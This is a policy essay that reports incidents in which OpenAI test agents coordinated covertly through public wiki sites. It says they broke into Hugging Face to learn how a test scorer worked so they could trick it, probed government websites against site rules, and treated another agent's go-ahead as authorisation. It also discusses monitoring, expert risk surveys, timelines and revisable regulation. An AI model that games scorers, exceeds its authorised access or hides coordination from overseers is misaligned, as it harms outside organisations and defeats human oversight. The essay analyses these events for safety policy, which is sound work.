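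Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary with the same title (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that previous accounts had blamed one or two agents.

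The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many continued for days after finding an answer that would have passed, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack improved no agent's score.

METR took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in, so the public mostly has to rely on the company's account of both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It admitted that it had not switched on its usual monitoring for these tests, and said its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

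### Public wikis and government websites

In September, Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites. According to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), outside investigators then found that the agents had used more than ten other sites in this way, though this did not amount to hacking.

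On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as well as Census Bureau data. The company found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, seen anything private or changed any SEC data, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

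The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a Department of Education website and failed. The department found no effect on its website or databases. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), Transluce's full account, dates the attempt to 17 June, when agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests. The agents were apparently trying to answer a research question about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per victim of racial bullying.

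Cable and colleagues found a similar failed attempt on Canada's national archives, where agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, but they do not confidently attribute it to OpenAI. Agents also probed websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, sometimes against the sites' rules. The researchers did not see an agent obtain non-public information in any of the data.

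OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's findings, and that most of the activity it had examined so far was routine research on public web pages. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe event the company had seen.

### Misbehaving together, and for weeks

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that agents can go wrong as a group. They had separate tasks and nobody had told them to cooperate, yet hundreds took up a common project that no human had given them. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others. One agent hesitated to run code at Hugging Face because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, which the first agent treated as permission.

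A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. This gives some support to the hope that AIs will keep each other in check, but the objectors did not stop the attack. Nearly all the agents ran on a single model, so the case is better evidence of how copies of one model monitor each other than of how competing systems would.

Detection was slow. Fifty-four days passed between an agent's first unauthorised use of the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Outsiders noticed much of what the company missed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before that alert, and Transluce reported the attempt on the Department of Education 100 days after it happened. This favours having many organisations, though not necessarily many AIs, because a single worldwide project would have fewer independent outsiders to catch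 its mistakes.

By RAND's definition, people lost control for a while in these cases, but there was always a way to get it back. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked away the model that had done most of the damage. It could do so because the agents were running on its own computers. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive or take power, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

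It is less clear how well the incidents predict the behaviour of AI that the public uses. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to break into systems during the hacking test when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the most capable models spend months inside companies before anyone else can use them. The Department of Education case also seems to have begun with an ordinary research question rather than a hacking test. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

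### Earlier judgements of the danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control in the strict sense. More than 100 independent experts guided the work, which drew on evidence from before December 2025. For such a loss of control to happen, according to the report, an AI has to be capable enough to undermine human control, have a tendency to do so, and have access to systems where it can do harm.

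Part of this judgement is out of date. The writers thought agents could not work on their own for long enough, because they lost track of longer tasks. Agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour. By late 2026 they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the July agents kept a shared project going for days.

The incidents do not overturn another part of the February judgement, which was that models could not reliably complete all the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers and stay there. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the July agents copied their model elsewhere. The judgement may still be correct about a permanent loss of control, but the safety margin has shrunk. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says in its summary of the February report that experts disagree widely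 about how likely such a loss is and that some consider it implausible.

In October, a review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI hard to control. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would hold outside the laboratory. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", a judgement that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses, rather than an estimate of probability.

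Deception had the broadest support of the eight properties. The two studies of self-replication contradicted each other, and the evidence leaned slightly against models understanding their own situation. No study rated highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. The summer's incidents fill part of that gap, since the agents attacked a real company, but they mostly show cheating, which is only one of the eight properties.

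Uuk and colleagues studied models from mid-2025 or earlier, and they warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without creating the danger they are studying. Governments that wait for proof of those abilities may get it only from a disaster. That risk is a better argument for acting early than any of the incidents. Three of the review's six authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, so they had no obvious reason to play down the evidence.

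Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave their ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others had written, and could change their answers in the next round. They rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), skipping any they didn't know about. They also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table below shows the five risks they rated most severe.

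| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe on present course | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts worried about racing and concentrated power almost equally, which weakens the case for using either one to prevent the other. Misaligned AI was outside their top five concerns, but they gave it a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions.

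These figures are beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues say that slightly different definitions could have changed them. A "catastrophe" here can also be much less severe than a permanent loss of control. The internet-wide botnet Amodei describes, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would qualify even if people later got rid of it. Saeri and colleagues also cite a separate forecasting tournament, whose participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

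The last column is the most relevant to haste. The experts expected "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to cut the chance of a catastrophe from racing by more than half. Nobody told them what those efforts would be, so each may have imagined a different policy. But they evidently thought governments and companies could achieve a lot without emergency powers.

### How much time there may be

In September, Amodei estimated that agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, which puts the start of the danger between March and September 2027. His estimate assumes that these agents would be as misaligned as the ones in July, and companies are working to prevent that. It also predicts only that agents could take over the internet, not that they will.

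Longer-term forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic estimated that AI did 26% of the company's research and development in August, but this is a rough guide at best because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate.

Automating a quarter of the work may speed up research less than it sounds. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast at 26%, twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Progress could therefore look manageable for a long time and then accelerate suddenly, unless the last few tasks turn out to be the hardest to automate. Governments that wait for a dramatic speed-up before they act could then act too late.

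Informed people disagree by a decade or more about when this might happen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, though earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take at least the better part of a decade. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

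The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating their Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1982 and signed it in 1991. If negotiations on an AI treaty started now and took as long, it would be signed in about 2035. That would be in time if Erdil is right, but probably much too late if Patel is.

But even Erdil sees about a 20% chance that self-improving AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, little more than two years away. Those odds would justify a good deal of preparation for almost any other danger. Both forecasts justify easy precautions, so the disagreement matters more for something as drastic as halting AI development for decades. Neither Patel nor Erdil was forecasting when people would lose control of AI, which could surpass every expert and still do what people wanted.

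### Whether institutions are too slow

Governments' reaction to the July attack supports the first premise well. Outside investigators published their findings 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, and the heads of AI companies briefed the UN Security Council nine weeks after it. Members of Congress wrote letters and proposed laws, including an AI Kill Switch Act that appears in material from Representative Lieu's office. Under the White House Accord, companies have until 31 December, 163 days after the announcement, to hire an outside auditor, and even this is voluntary.

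According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would have grown by about 70% in those 163 days, so the auditors will start work on noticeably more capable agents than the ones that caused the alarm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that arrangements for responsible AI are growing but not keeping pace with the spread of AI. But institutions have not always been late. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already listed loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess.

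Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that institutions change slowly but find this partly reassuring. They think AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt new technology decades after it is invented. If hospitals take ten years to let an AI prescribe drugs without a doctor, regulators have that long to learn how to supervise it.

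Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that AI will be running everything by 2030, and it should slow gradual disempowerment. It offers much less protection against runaway agents, which can harm organisations that never adopted them, as when agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. AI companies also adopt AI fastest, and a dangerous system would probably appear first inside one of them.

Kapoor and colleagues want society to rely on many defences, not only alignment. They consider resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected. For example, a hospital could practise working on paper for a week, and a power company could keep controls that work without the internet. Such measures would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2028 or 2040, and they wouldn't require a world authority. They also weaken the second premise, because people can recover from more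 kinds of failure if essential services can run without computers.

Resilience would not help much, though, against a superintelligence that could defeat all opposition. It also takes time to build, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI will be just as slow to replace old equipment and train their staff. Anyone who wants to rely on resilience therefore has a reason to start soon.

### The danger of deciding in a panic

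The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Entrenching bad measures is especially serious for a worldwide authority, because they might last forever and there would be no country outside it where people could see whether other rules worked better.

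Frightened governments do pass laws that remain in force after the fear has faded. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which gave legislators a chance to reconsider them, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. In 2013 Americans learned that officials had used one of the other two to collect the phone records of millions of people, and Congress ended that programme two years later.

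If agents did something far worse than the July attack, governments might within weeks set up a body with sweeping powers over chips and research. People who dread that outcome should want somebody to work out good rules calmly beforehand, because refusing to plan doesn't prevent haste. A government in a panic will probably use whatever draft is available.

Governments can also act quickly without settling everything for good. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol at first required them only to halve their use of the main chemicals responsible, which was not enough to save the ozone layer. But it also required regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. They had three years to strengthen the agreement because the ozone layer was thinning over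 decades, but governments might not have that long to correct a first agreement on AI.

A simple model shows why rules that governments can revise are attractive. Let q be the share of the total risk that comes before governments can work out good rules. Suppose hasty rules remove a share a of the risk while they are in force, and good rules remove a larger share b. Hasty rules that last for ever remove a. Waiting for good rules removes (1 − q)b. Starting with hasty rules and replacing them later removes

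qa + (1 − q)b

which is better than either. The next table uses invented values of 30% for a and 60% for b.

| Share of the risk that comes early | Hasty rules for ever | Wait for good rules | Hasty rules, then good ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (dangerous AI is probably far off) | 30% | 48% | 54% |
| 70% (dangerous AI is probably close) | 30% | 18% | 39% |

The model assumes that hasty rules do no harm of their own and that governments replace them, which the Patriot Act gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that a rule can be both strong and easy to revise. If the early rules removed only 5% of the risk, the last figure in the table would fall from 39% to 21.5%, and a person who expected dangerous AI soon would do better with the strong rules, even if they were permanent. This is the best reason for accepting a permanent regime now, but it holds only for someone fairly confident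 that the danger is near and that the regime would work.

### Early steps that governments can undo

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and to let independent investigators examine the worst cases, according to The Decoder. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) includes some of these ideas in a list of measures that both sides of that debate accept, though they disagree about much else. Developers would have to be open about their work and submit to independent audits. Governments would learn to track AI progress, and nobody would let AI run critical systems by itself or improve itself without monitoring.

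The July attack suggests that such modest steps can matter. OpenAI already had a monitoring system that could have raised the alarm in time, and it had several warnings between May and early July. A rule that companies must monitor every agent with access to powerful tools, and report unauthorised internet access within a few days, might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a false alarm does lead to a pause, the company loses a few hours of testing. A regulator who found the rule too strict could relax it the following week.

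Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that small steps are too slow if powerful AI is coming soon. Amodei has said that governments should start with transparency laws and use what they learn to write stricter ones. But he expects powerful AI within one or two years, and legislatures could easily spend that long on the first step. His plan for embedded evaluators and speed limits goes further, but the objection still applies to anyone who expects dangerous AI soon and asks only for more information.

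Governments could gain time by passing the stricter rules in advance and leaving them dormant. For instance, a law could require all the leading developers to stop training larger models for 90 days if a company's agents escaped and stayed out of its control for more than a week. The halt would end after 90 days unless legislators voted to extend it. Choosing the trigger is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it is still hard to say how capable a model must be before mandatory precautions are justified, and a trigger based on visible failures would be useless against an AI that hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped.

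Doing nothing can also be hard to reverse. If a government lets a company publish the weights of a powerful model and they turn out to be dangerous, it can't take them back, whereas it could impose a six-month delay on publication and cancel it the next day.
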